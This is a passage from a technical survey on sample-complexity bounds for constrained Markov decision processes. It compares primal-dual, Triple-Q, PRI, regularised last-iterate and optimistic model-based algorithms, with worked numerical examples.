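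1 / ((1−γ)⁸ ζ⁴ ε⁴),

where all values are on the usual scale from 0 to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, the formulas for rounds and runs per round multiply to 25 million runs, leaving out constants.

The bound doesn't contain S, but it still depends on the number of parameters d. The theorem assumes that a matrix describing how the policy responds to its parameters has no eigenvalue below some positive constant, and this constant is hidden in the bound. Under the paper's assumptions, the eigenvalues have a bounded sum, so the smallest eigenvalue, and therefore the constant, is at most of order 1/d.

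More samples don't remove the loss of reward that arises when no choice of parameters comes close to the best policy, or when the linear fit is poor in the states that the best policy visits. The margin κ also has to cover the error of the fit, so the learner would need to know that error in advance. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so it doesn't cover the last policy alone. Ding and colleagues later added a similar margin to NPG-PD and proved zero average violation for table policies with exact advantages if ε is less than ζ/2.

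The kind of simulator C-NPG-PDA needs is less clear. Bai and colleagues list it as needing no generative model, but their procedure for estimating values takes access to one as an input. A local simulator, which can return to visited states, should be enough, because the runs start either from ordinary starting states or from states that the current policy has visited.

The experiment compared κ = 0.5 with κ = 0 over 7,000 rounds on one random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.8. Setting the margin κ to 0.5 removed the constraint violation that persisted with κ = 0, and the reward converged at least as fast. The policy had 35 features for only 50 state-action pairs, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the method performs on problems too large for a table.

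## Solving the constrained problem with any ordinary solver

Liu, Yang and Vaswani avoid designing a new learning rule for constrained problems. They run the primal-dual loop and let any existing solver handle the ordinary problem with reward r + λc in each round:

1. Choose a set of state-action pairs, query the simulator N times at each, and store the next states in a buffer.
2. Start at λ = 0. Give the solver the buffer and the reward r + λc, and get back a policy.
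3. Use the buffer to estimate the policy's constraint value.
4. Update λ as usual, with a shifted threshold b′ and the cap U = 2/(ζ(1−γ)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K rounds and return the mixture of the K policies.

Only step 1 uses the simulator. Step 3 is necessary because the solver's guarantee covers only the combined reward, and an unsafe policy can score well on that. An empirical model would give both values at once, but a model-free solver doesn't.

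### How the errors add up

Let f bound two errors. The solver's policy comes within (1+λ)f of the best combined value, and the estimated constraint value is within f of the true one. (The factor 1+λ is there because the combined reward can be as large as 1+λ.) The general theorem then guarantees, with high probability:

- Relaxed feasibility: with b′ = b − 2f, the mixture loses at most 4f in reward and misses the threshold by at most 6f.
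- Strict feasibility: with b′ = b + 4f and f ≤ ζ/6, the mixture meets the threshold and loses at most 16f/(ζ(1−γ)) in reward.

The proof compares each round's policy with the best policy π*. Writing V̂ for estimated values, π* earns at most

λ (V̂_c − b + 2f) + 2f

more than the estimated reward of the round's policy. The errors multiplied by λ could be large, since λ can go up to U, but lowering the threshold by 2f absorbs them. That leaves 2f. The updates of λ add another f if there are K = U²/(f²(1−γ)²) rounds, and going from estimated to true rewards adds the last f. On the constraint side, the mixture's estimated value is at most 3f below b′ and its true value at most f lower still, which makes 6f in total.

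Under strict feasibility, the same 4f is why the threshold is raised by 4f. The comparison is now with the best policy for a threshold of b + 6f, which can earn up to 6f/(ζ(1−γ)) less than π* because each unit of margin can reduce the reward by up to 1/(ζ(1−γ)). The proof allows twice that loss, 12f/(ζ(1−γ)), and the remaining errors raise the 12 to 16.

In the one-state example with ε = 0.5 and ζ = 2, relaxed feasibility requires f = 0.083 and strict feasibility requires f = 0.00625. Strict feasibility therefore requires estimates 13 times as accurate, and so about 180 times as many samples. The number of rounds rises from 1.4 million to 256 million. Even the relaxed version requires an estimate of ζ to set the cap U, though that estimate affects only the number of rounds.

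### Mirror-descent value iteration

Liu and colleagues use a variant of mirror-descent value iteration, which Kozuno, Yang and colleagues analysed for ordinary MDPs in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022). Mirror descent penalises each policy update for moving far from the previous policy. As the weight of the penalty goes to zero, the update reduces to picking the action whose estimates have the largest sum over all updates so far.

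The solver splits the buffer into T batches, each with M next states per pair. It starts with all values at zero, and update t works as follows:

1. For every pair, set Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + λc(s, a) + γ × (the average of V_t over the next states in batch t).
2. Add Q_t to a running total, G_t = G_{t−1} + Q_t.
3. In every state, set V_{t+1}(s) to the largest total in G_t minus the largest total in G_{t−1}.

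Suppose a state has two actions, with totals of 45 and 44 after nine updates. In the next batch, the first action has a combined reward of 0.5 and an average next-state value of 5, so with γ = 0.9 its new estimate is 5.0. The second has a combined reward of 0.2 and an average of 6, which is high by chance, so its estimate is 5.6. Ordinary value iteration would switch to the second action and use 5.6 as the state's value. Here the totals become 50 and 49.6, so the first action is still preferred and the state's new value is 50 − 45 = 5.

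Independent errors partly cancel in the totals, so a single unlucky batch matters less. The average over T batches of M samples is about as accurate as one estimate from TM samples. But the crude early estimates stay in the total, and their effect fades only as 1/T. The solver therefore needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)²f) updates, each using 1/((1−γ)f) samples per pair. To evaluate a policy, the learner runs similar updates with c as the reward and the policy held fixed, then averages the resulting values.

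Kozuno and colleagues proved that this kind of solver reaches the optimal sample count for small errors without the rounds of large and small batches that variance-reduced value iteration needs. Their version also gradually gives old estimates less weight, so it needs fewer updates with larger batches.

### The same sample bounds as with a model

With this solver and a table of states, Liu and colleagues get

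- SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility,
- SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples for strict feasibility,

up to logarithmic factors. These are the bounds that Vaswani and colleagues proved for planning in an empirical model, and one power of the horizon better than CSPDA under strict feasibility. So when a simulator is available, avoiding a transition model need not cost extra samples, at least for small errors.

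The solver's guarantee holds only for errors f up to (1−γ)², which is 0.01 at γ = 0.9. Even when a larger error is acceptable, the learner must therefore draw about 1/(1−γ)⁷ samples per pair, or 10 million. At ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives only 1,000, and the model-based guarantee covers that case. The restriction matters less for strict feasibility, which needs a small f anyway. With ε = 1 and ζ = 2, the theorem requires f = 0.0125.

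A different solver can remove much of this limit. Variance-reduced value iteration allows f up to 1. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another solver that reaches SA/((1−γ)³ε²) with a simulator. Liu and colleagues also show that planning in an empirical model fits their framework and extends the guarantee to every ε up to 1/(1−γ), but this makes the method model-based.

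### Is it model-free?

The framework doesn't estimate transition probabilities, but its buffer takes too much memory for it to be "model-free" in the stricter sense. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the solver needs about 10,000 batches, ignoring constant factors, each with 1,000 samples for each state-action pair. The buffer then holds 100 billion next states, while a full transition table has 10 million entries.

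More generally, the buffer has at least as many entries as an empirical model built from the same samples. The solver keeps its batches separate for the proof. It computes V_t only from earlier batches, so the errors in batch t are independent of the values being averaged. If the learner merged all the batches into one set of counts, it would have an empirical model and would need the model-based guarantee.

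Because the algorithm keeps its buffer across rounds, the solver computes each policy from the whole buffer, and the evaluation step then evaluates that policy on the same samples. The proof in the 2025 preprint treats the errors as if the policy didn't depend on those samples, which looks like a gap. Using a second buffer for evaluation and a fixed grid of values for λ, like the one in the model-based algorithm, should fix this with about twice as many samples.

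Could the learner draw new samples and discard them instead? For a single solve, it can. Kozuno and colleagues' algorithm draws each batch when it needs it, and stores only one table of SA totals and a few arrays of length S. But the constrained loop calls the solver K times, and K is 100 million here for ζ = 2. New samples in every round would multiply the number of queries by that factor. For relaxed feasibility, the bound would become

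SA / ((1−γ)⁷ζ²ε⁴),

which no longer matches the model-based one. If the simulator is a program with a seeded random number generator, the learner could save the seed and generate identical samples in each round. This needs no buffer and gives the same policies, but the simulator has to do all the work again each time.

A better solution is to use fewer rounds. With one constraint, the learner can find λ by bisection, as it could with a stored model. Bisection still works with noisy comparisons, provided that every estimate is accurate to within f. A comparison can then be wrong only if the policy's constraint value is within f of b′. After a wrong comparison, the search may discard the half of the interval that contains the optimal multiplier, but the two policies left at the end still have estimated values on either side of b′. The inequality in the theorem's proof holds for both, so mixing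 them adds at most w/(4(1−γ)) to the reward loss for a final interval of width w, as it did with a stored model.

For f = 0.01, a width of 0.004 is enough, and the search takes 14 solver calls instead of 100 million. The learner can draw new samples for each call and estimate constraint values from simulated runs, which adds comparatively few queries. Drawing new samples also avoids the gap in the proof. The table compares the options for strict feasibility with ζ = 2. It leaves out evaluation runs, storage for the final mixture and constants in the sample formula.

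| How the solver gets its samples | Queries per pair | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| One buffer for all rounds | 10 million | 100 billion |
| One buffer, merged into a model | 10 million | up to 10 million |
| New samples in all 100 million rounds | 10¹⁵ | about 13,000 |
| New samples in 14 rounds of bisection | 140 million | about 13,000 |

The method in the last row is model-free in the strict sense, with memory of order SA, and its sample bound matches the model-based one up to logarithmic factors. This combination follows from Liu and colleagues' error analysis and the solver's guarantee, though they don't propose it. It does not extend directly to several constraints, for the same reason that bisection in a stored model doesn't.

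### Large state spaces

Liu and colleagues also treat linear CMDPs, which can have far too many states for a table. Each state-action pair is described by a known list of d numbers, called features. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Liu (2025) gives the example of a robot's sensor readings, which a short list of features can summarise. The reward, the constraint signal and the probability of each next state must all be linear functions of these features. For example, an environment might have d basic kinds of behaviour, with every pair a known blend of them. Once a learner has learned the d basic kinds, it can predict the outcome of any blend, however many states there are.

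The learner queries only a small core set of about d pairs. In each update, the solver computes new estimates Q_t for these pairs and fits a linear function to them, which gives estimates for all other pairs. The solver can compute the value of a next state when needed, so it never has to list the states.

The choice of pairs matters because a linear fit can magnify errors. Suppose a quantity depends linearly on one number x between 0 and 1, and each measurement may be off by 0.01. If the measurements are at x = 0 and x = 1, the fitted line is off by at most 0.01 anywhere in between, but if they are at x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, it can be off by 0.99 at x = 1. A well-chosen core set limits the magnification to a factor of √(2d) for every pair in the environment.

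This is why the learner needs a simulator it can query at any pair. The most informative pairs may be extreme ones that a sensible policy would rarely reach or that would be dangerous to try. Data from an agent's ordinary behaviour might all lie close together, like the measurements at 0.50 and 0.51.

The sample bounds are

- d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility,
- d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

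up to logarithmic factors, for ε up to 1. One factor of d counts the pairs in the core set. The other comes from the magnified errors, since reducing them by √d takes d times as many samples. With d = 50, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 25 million samples in total. For a table with a million states and 10 actions, the corresponding formula gives 10 billion.

The bounds don't cover the work of finding the core set. As written, Liu and colleagues' procedure repeatedly searches all state-action pairs for the one whose prediction is most uncertain. In a very large state space, that search would need a shortcut. The guarantee also assumes that the features describe the environment exactly.

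The published version of the paper adds a proof that strict feasibility requires d²/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples on some linear problems, so Liu and colleagues' algorithm is optimal except for one factor of the horizon. For ordinary linear problems, *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (2023) had already removed this factor by giving less weight to pairs whose next-state values vary a lot. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't use this idea because the variances depend on λ, so every round would need its own core set and samples. That is prohibitive with millions of rounds, but not with the dozen or so that bisection takes. For a single constraint, bisection with the 2023 solver should therefore match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, when the required error is small enough for the solver's guarantee to hold.

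## Learning with neither a simulator nor a stored model

Without a simulator, an agent can't sample a rare state at will to reduce uncertainty about its value. Triple-Q (Wei et al., 2021) was the first model-free method for CMDPs with a proven guarantee in this setting. It learns over K episodes of H steps each and stores little more than two tables of values.

### How Triple-Q works

The first table's entry Q(h, s, a) estimates the reward the agent will still collect in the episode if it takes action a in state s at step h. The second table's entry C(h, s, a) does the same for the constraint signal. A single number Z, called the virtual queue, tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the threshold b. In each state, the agent takes the action with the largest value of

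Q(h, s, a) + (Z/η) C(h, s, a),

where η = K^0.2. The ratio Z/η is the multiplier λ of the primal-dual loop. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every entry of both tables to H, the largest possible total, and set Z to 0.
2. At each step, take the action a with the largest combined value, observe the next state s′, and choose the next action a′ in the same way.
3. Move Q(h, s, a) part of the way towards r + Q(h+1, s′, a′) plus a bonus, and C(h, s, a) equally far towards c + C(h+1, s′, a′) plus the same bonus.
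4. After every K^0.6 episodes, which make up one frame, add b + κ to Z and subtract the average estimated signal per episode in that frame. Cut Z off at 0. The number κ is a small safety margin.
5. Reset the visit counts, raise all entries of Q slightly, and start the next frame. If either entry for a pair has reached H, set both back to H.

Z takes its name from the theory of communication networks. In each frame, b + κ jobs join a queue, the collected signal counts as jobs served, and Z is the number still waiting. With K = 100,000, there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes, and η is 10. If b + κ is 3 and the agent averages a signal of 2.5 in a frame, Z rises by 0.5 and the multiplier by 0.05.

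The multiplier stays fixed within a frame so that the tables have time to adjust to it. If it changed too often, the tables would always be out of date, but changing it too rarely would slow the search for the right value.

The high starting values and the bonus, which shrinks with the number of visits, make rarely tried actions look better than they are. The agent therefore tries them, which takes the place of arbitrary queries to a simulator. The proof guarantees that, with high probability, the combined value is never too low, although either table on its own may underestimate. A change in the multiplier could break this guarantee, which the small increase in step 5 prevents.

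### Two departures from Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning updates an entry with the largest value available in the next state. Triple-Q instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there, as in an older method called SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action). Suppose the next state offers a risky action with 4 units of reward and no signal still to come, and a safe action with 1 unit of reward and 4 of signal. At λ = 2, the safe action scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the risky one scores 4, so the agent takes the safe action. Taking the maximum in each table separately would pass back a reward of 4 and a signal of 4, a combination that neither action offers. The SARSA update passes back the safe action's own values, a reward of 1 and a signal of 4.

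The learning rate also falls more slowly than usual. On the t-th visit to a pair within a frame, the entry moves a fraction (χ+1)/(χ+t) of the way to its new target, with χ = K^0.2. For K = 100,000, this fraction is 0.1 on the 100th visit, compared with 0.01 for a plain average. Each entry is then roughly an average of the targets from the latest eleventh of its visits, which makes it noisier.

The proof needs this slow decay. In Q-learning without constraints, the estimates are reliably too high, so an error can grow by a factor of 1 + 1/H with each step back through the episode and still end up less than three times as large. Q and C aren't reliably too high on their own, so the proof has to apply the extra 1/χ to the full value instead of the error, and χ must grow with K to keep the resulting loss small.

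With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the two tables and the visit counts hold 300,000 numbers, while a separate transition table for each step could hold 100 million. At each step the agent compares ten weighted sums and updates one entry in each table. It goes through every entry in the tables only once per frame.

### The guarantee and its threshold

Regret in this setting is the sum over all episodes of V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k), where π_k is the policy in episode k. Wei and colleagues prove that for large K it is of order

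H⁴ √(SA) K^(4/5) / ζ,

up to logarithms, and that the cumulative violation is zero.

The exponent 4/5 comes from balancing three errors. Let η and χ both equal K^x, and let a frame have K^α episodes.

- The slow learning rate and the fluctuations of the queue cost K^(1−x).
- Learning the tables again in every frame costs K^(1−α/2+x/2).
- The queue can hold a backlog of order η at the end, and each unit in it represents K^α episodes' worth of missing signal, so the unpaid shortfall is of order K^(α+x).

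All three equal K^(4/5) when x = 1/5 and α = 3/5. The margin κ shrinks as K^(−1/5), so over K episodes it also provides slack of order K^(4/5), with a constant large enough to cover the backlog and any overestimate of the signal. The margin reduces the reward per episode by at most Hκ/ζ.

The proof requires κ to be at most ζ/2, which holds once

K ≥ ( 16 √(SAH⁶ι³) / ζ )⁵, with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH) K).

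For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ζ = 0.5, the threshold is about 6 × 10⁵² episodes. At a million episodes per second, running them would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years. The threshold is this large mainly because of the logarithmic factor ι, which is about 16,000 at this K and is raised to the power 7.5. If ι were 1, the threshold would be about 2 × 10²¹ episodes.

Even there, the reward guarantee is weak. At the threshold, the bound on average regret per episode is 13H/16, or 4.06 when the maximum reward per episode is 5. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 10⁵⁶ episodes.

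Triple-Q may learn something useful in fewer episodes than this, but nobody can run it with the prescribed margin κ. For a million episodes on this problem, the formula gives κ ≈ 27 million, although the signal in an episode can't exceed 5. After one frame the multiplier would be about 1.7 million, and the agent would practically ignore the reward. A practical version has to use a far smaller κ, which the theorem doesn't cover.

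### How later slack cancels early breaches

Zero cumulative violation means that the shortfalls b − V_c(π_k) add up to at most zero. In the one-state example, the primal-dual loop repeated a cycle of one risky round and four safe ones. With b = 8, the risky round falls short by 8 and each safe round exceeds the threshold by 2, so the cumulative violation over the cycle is zero. The hard violation is 8 per cycle, or 160,000 over 100,000 rounds.

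Triple-Q can behave the same way, because within a frame it acts greedily for one fixed multiplier. It also begins with Z = 0, so it ignores the constraint in the first frame. An agent that always played risky for 20,000 episodes and then always played safe for 80,000 would also have zero cumulative violation. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, where later savings make up for earlier waste, but not for injuries.

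### Experiments with Triple-Q

Wei and colleagues tested the table version on a grid world in which the agent should reach a destination quickly and hit obstacles at most six times on average. Over five trials, it learned to satisfy the limit and earn a high reward within about 20,000 episodes. With so few episodes, they presumably used a much smaller margin than the theorem prescribes.

The theorem covers only deploying a policy picked at random from all K stored policies, so the researchers also tried a heuristic that doesn't require storing them all. After 40,000 training steps, they froze both tables and let only the queue keep changing. The changing queue makes the agent alternate between actions. The agent with frozen tables did about as well as the one that kept learning.

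Deep Triple-Q replaces the tables with neural networks and updates the queue every three episodes. In its test task, a simulated agent moves to a goal on a plane. Each step in a hazardous area adds a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 15. Deep Triple-Q learned a safe policy with high reward in about 0.45 million steps, while WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) took 4.5 million. The comparison isn't quite even, since WCSAC guards against runs with unusually high cost and Triple-Q limits only the average.

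A year later, *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward…* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) adapted the method to systems that never restart. Its algorithm, Triple-QA, treats the long-run average as a discounted problem whose horizon grows as K^(1/6), where K now counts single steps, and uses frames of K^(2/3) steps. Regret is of order K^(5/6), again with zero cumulative violation once K is large enough. The learner must know a bound on the bias span W. With 10 states, 2 actions, W = 5 and a margin of 0.1 per step, the theorem applies after about 6 × 10³¹ steps.

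### Finding the few random decisions

The model-based methods of the time already achieved regret of order √K, and the Triple-Q paper left open whether a model-free method could match them. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, showed that one can, on problems that satisfy an extra condition. Since one constraint calls for at most one random decision, nearly all of an optimal policy can be deterministic. Their algorithm, PRI, looks for the exception in three phases:

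1. Pruning: run Triple-Q repeatedly for short periods, with and without a given action. If the reward is about the same without it and the constraint still holds, remove the action for good.
2. Refinement: with one constraint, at most two deterministic policies remain. Run both, estimate their rewards and signals, and adjust how often to use each.
3. Identification: run the resulting mixture for K more episodes and count how often it takes each action in each state at each step. The proportions define a single policy.

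A learner with a model can calculate the occupancy measures needed to merge a mixture into one policy. PRI has no model, so it estimates them by counting visits, which takes memory of order SAH.

Regret is of order H√K and the cumulative violation is zero. The final policy meets the threshold and comes within about 1/√K of the best reward. The probability that it fails to do so also shrinks as 1/√K. Zhou and colleagues also prove that on some of these problems every online learner must have either regret or violation of order H√K, whether or not it stores a model.

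The extra condition is that the problem is "well separated". Removing an action that every optimal policy needs must either lower the best reward or break the constraint by at least some fixed amount, and K must be large enough for the pruning phase to detect this. The requirement on K is severe because the pruning phase treats two average rewards as equal if they differ by at most 4/K^0.03. Detecting a loss of 0.1 therefore requires K above 40^(1/0.03), or about 2.5 × 10⁵³.

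The experiments again went much better than the theory guarantees. On a small synthetic problem with a best reward of 1.573 per episode, PRI and Triple-Q each ran for 8 million episodes. Triple-Q fell short of the best reward by an average of 0.196 per episode and PRI by 0.009, and both had zero cumulative violation. PRI's final policy had a reward of 1.561 and a signal of 2.016, above the threshold of 2. On a grid world with a cost limit of 0.5, PRI's final policy had a cost of 0.499, and its total regret was about a nineteenth of Triple-Q's. The grid-world version of PRI had an added rule that stops unpromising comparisons early.

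### Counting only the breaches

Under hard violation, slack in one episode can't cancel a breach in another. With small changes, PRI keeps hard violation to order √K on well-separated problems. In 2024, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff gave a model-free method with sublinear hard violation for linear CMDPs. It doesn't need a policy that clears the threshold by a margin, but Yu, Wei and Lee describe it as computationally inefficient in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026). They also compare two 2026 results by Peng and co-authors, who reach √K with such a policy and K^(3/4) without one.

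Yu and colleagues' algorithm, from October 2026, achieves regret and hard violation of order √K, and the bound does not depend on the margin ζ. The reward and the constraint may change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the learner sees them afterwards and some policy satisfies every version of the constraint. The transition probabilities must stay fixed.

The algorithm changes the queue in two ways. First, only estimated breaches add to Z, so slack in one episode can't offset a breach in another. Second, the learner subtracts a small amount from Z in every episode. In Triple-Q, the queue shrinks because some policy clears the threshold by ζ, so it can grow very long when ζ is tiny. Here, the subtraction limits its growth. The subtracted amounts add up to order √K, so they can hide only that much violation. The multiplier grows exponentially with Z, so it rises sharply if breaches continue.

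A tabular problem with S states and A actions is a linear CMDP with d = SA features. For the 10-state problem, the leading terms of the bound, without constants and logarithms, fall below 0.5 for both averages after about 40 million episodes. The corresponding formula for Triple-Q gives about 2 × 10²⁰ episodes.

This result is model-free only in the looser sense. After every episode, the learner recomputes its estimates from all the transitions it has seen, so its memory grows with K and its computing time with K². In the tabular case, it could store counts of those transitions instead, but the counts would be an empirical model. For problems without constraints, Ji and Li's variant of Q-learning achieves the best possible regret with memory of order SA. None of the constrained methods here does the equivalent on every problem, though no published lower bound appears to rule it out.

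*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) allows the environment to change over time and obtains regret of order B^(1/4) K^(3/4), where B measures the total change. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows no constraint violations in any training episode.

### A guarantee for the final policy

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, because the learner can keep cycling between policies while their average performance improves. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy, with online access and without a transition model. The guarantee covers problems that lack the separation PRI needs.

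In each round, the learner runs its current policy for one episode and adds the result to its data. It uses all the data so far to estimate the policy's reward and constraint values, with a bonus for poorly explored actions. It then multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of the action's estimated value, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and updates the multiplier.

The stability comes from regularisation, which adds two terms to the Lagrangian, both with a small weight τ. One is a bonus for random behaviour, like the one Lu and colleagues use. The other is a penalty of τλ²/2 that discourages large multipliers. With step size η, the multiplier's update becomes

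λ_new = (1 − ητ) λ − η (V_c(π) − b),

cut off at 0 and at a cap.

Without these terms, the Lagrangian is linear in λ and in the policy's occupancy measure. A small change in λ can make the best policy jump from one extreme to the other, and the policy and λ can circle the solution indefinitely because nothing pulls them towards it. The terms create exactly one resting point. Each round multiplies a measure of the squared distance to that point by at most 1 − ητ, apart from estimation errors and a small error from the step size.

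The loop settles slightly away from the true solution, with V_c below the threshold by exactly τλ. In the one-state example with τ = 0.1, it settles at λ ≈ 1.13 and chooses the safe action with probability 0.789, so V_c is 7.89 instead of 8. With τ = 0.01, V_c is 7.99. A smaller τ reduces this bias but also weakens the friction.

This trade-off determines the number of episodes. Keeping the bias within ε requires τ to be of order ε. After K episodes, the squared distance to the resting point is of order 1/(τ√K). For the values to be accurate to ε, this squared distance must be at most of order ε². Therefore √K is of order 1/ε³, and K is of order 1/ε⁶.

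An earlier analysis by Müller and co-authors required on the order of 1/ε¹⁴ samples. Their proof couldn't rule out that the multiplier settles at its cap, where the shortfall may be larger than τλ. To limit the effect of this, they let the cap grow as 1/ε, which forced them to reduce τ to ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap of 2H(1 + log A)/ζ is always above the value where the multiplier settles. With 2 actions, 5 steps and ζ = 0.5, the cap is about 34 and the multiplier settles below 17.

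They also list two model-based results with guarantees for the final policy, by Kitamura and co-authors (2024) and by Zuo and co-authors (2026). The table shows how the bounds grow as ε shrinks.

| Method | Stores a model | Episodes | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and co-authors | yes | 1/ε¹⁴ | 16,384 times |
| Kitamura and co-authors | yes | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |
| Zuo and co-authors | yes | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
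| Tran and colleagues, all past data | no | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Tran and colleagues, new data each round | no | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |

For this kind of guarantee, the best known exponent is the same with and without a model. Tran and colleagues point out that the improvement comes from the analysis, which a model-based learner could also use. The known lower bound grows only as 1/ε², much more slowly than the upper bound.

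The other factors are large as well. For a table and one constraint, the bound using all past data is

(SA)³ H¹⁶ / (ζ⁶ε⁶),

without constants and logarithms. For the problem with 10 states and ε = 0.5, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ episodes. The final policy may also miss the threshold by up to ε. Raising the threshold in advance could remove this violation, but the estimates would then have to be more accurate by a factor of order H/ζ. Here that factor is 10, and its sixth power multiplies the number of episodes by a million.

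Both versions again need a lot of memory. The version with the better exponent keeps every transition it has seen. The other can discard its data after each round, but each round needs a batch of order 1/ε⁶ episodes. The learner could avoid storing the batch by working backwards from the last step and collecting new episodes for each step. It would then already have the values of the next states and could add each observation to a running average as it arrives. Tran and colleagues don't propose this change, but it should reduce memory to order SAH while requiring H times as many episodes.

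Their experiment tests whether regularisation stabilises learning on a small synthetic problem whose exact solution they could compute. Over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised version's early oscillations died down and it then stayed nearly flat, while the same method with τ = 0 kept oscillating more widely. Over 30 runs, regularisation substantially reduced the fluctuations, whether the method used all past data or new data each round.

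## Building the model from ordinary experience

A learner without a simulator can also store a model built from the transitions it happens to see. Liu, Li and Yang give an algorithm that does this and, under relaxed feasibility, needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same order as for a problem without a constraint. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, that is about 10 million episodes. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the model has a separate table for each of the H steps.

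### The algorithm

In each of K episodes, the learner does the following:

1. Add a bonus to every reward and every constraint signal in the current model. The bonus is larger for actions with fewer visits.
2. Run the primal-dual loop in this model for T rounds, with a shifted threshold b′ and a grid of λ values, as in the simulator algorithm.
3. Pick one of the T policies at random and follow it for the whole episode.
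4. Count the observed transitions. When the number of visits to an action, in a given state at a given step, has doubled, replace the model's probabilities there with the frequencies seen since the last replacement.

At the end it returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes.

The bonus has the form

51σ √(L/N) + 60HL/N,

where N is the number of transitions behind the estimate, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's estimated value, and L is a logarithm of the problem size, K and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. The learner computes it separately for reward and signal and cuts every estimated total off at H. If an action leads only to states of similar value, σ is small and so is the first term, because a mistake about where the action leads hardly matters.

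With high probability, any policy fixed in advance looks at least as good and at least as safe in this model as it really is, so the best policy still meets the threshold there. The learner therefore doesn't need the search through many candidate models that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues used to ensure that the problem had a solution. But the policies the agent follows also tend to look safer than they are. Over K episodes, the overestimates of reward and of signal each add up to order √(SAH³K).

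### The two thresholds

For relaxed feasibility, the average overestimate per episode falls below ε once K is of order SAH³/ε². The algorithm also lowers the threshold by ε/2, so some policy exceeds the new threshold by at least ε/2 even if ζ is zero. The optimal multiplier is then at most 2H/ε, so the learner can set the cap U without knowing ζ.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm raises the threshold by Δ = ζε/(2H), which costs at most ε/2 in reward. Over K episodes this adds KΔ of required signal, which has to cover the overestimates of order √(SAH³K). That takes K of order SAH³/Δ², or

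SAH⁵ / (ζ²ε²)

episodes. With ζ = 2 in the same problem, Δ is 0.1 and the formula gives 250 million episodes.

The returned mixture includes policies from the first episodes, when the model was built from very little data, so a single policy drawn from it may miss the threshold by a lot.

### Where the factor of S went

Optimistic methods for online CMDPs date from 2020. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analysed four of them, two based on linear programs and two on multipliers. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) added OPDOP, which improves its policy by one small step per episode instead of planning from scratch. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) put the regret bounds in common units: H²√(S³AK)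 for the four methods and H³√(S²AK) for OPDOP. For the problem above, these bounds convert to 10¹⁴ and 10¹³ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for the 2026 algorithm. The older linear-programming methods have one advantage, because Efroni and colleagues bound their hard violation, while Liu, Li and Yang bound only cumulative violation.

Much of the improvement comes from a tighter proof. Like the early simulator proofs, the older proofs lose at least one factor of S because the estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated probabilities.

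For ordinary problems, Azar, Osband and Munos avoided this in 2017 by comparing the estimated values with those of the best policy, which don't depend on the samples. Their argument uses the fact that the best policy is best from every state at every step. In a CMDP it isn't, because from some states a policy that ignores the constraint would earn more reward.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the fact that planning runs backwards from the last step. The values at step 6 depend only on the tables for step 6 and later, so the samples in the table for step 5 are fresh. However, the agent's earlier experience influences which actions it tries, and so how many samples each table holds. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fixing a "profile", a record of which estimates the learner had updated by which episode,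 and proving the result for every possible profile at once.

If the learner updated its estimates after every visit, the number of profiles would grow exponentially with K, far too fast for the proof. With the doubling rule, each estimate changes only about log₂ K times, and the logarithm of the number of profiles is of order SAH, up to logarithmic factors. The rule leaves some data unused, but the learner always uses at least a quarter of what it has seen. For example, after the 64th visit to an action, its estimate uses visits 33 to 64 and stays fixed until the 128th visit.

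A constraint disrupts the backward order, because whether the agent can take a risky action at the last step depends on how much signal it expects to collect at the first. A solver that imposes the constraint directly therefore makes every step's policy depend on every table. For a fixed λ, this dependence disappears. λ itself still depends on all the data, but the grid handles that, as it did with a simulator. With H = 10 and ε = 1, the relaxed grid has on the order of 10,000 points, and only the logarithm of that number, about 9, enters the bound. Vaswani and colleagues also had to add random numbers to the rewards, which is unnecessary here because each step has its own table.

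### A gap in the proof

One step of the argument doesn't seem to hold. Backward planning finds the best policy when the reward of each action is fixed, but here the bonus depends on σ, and therefore on what the policy does later.

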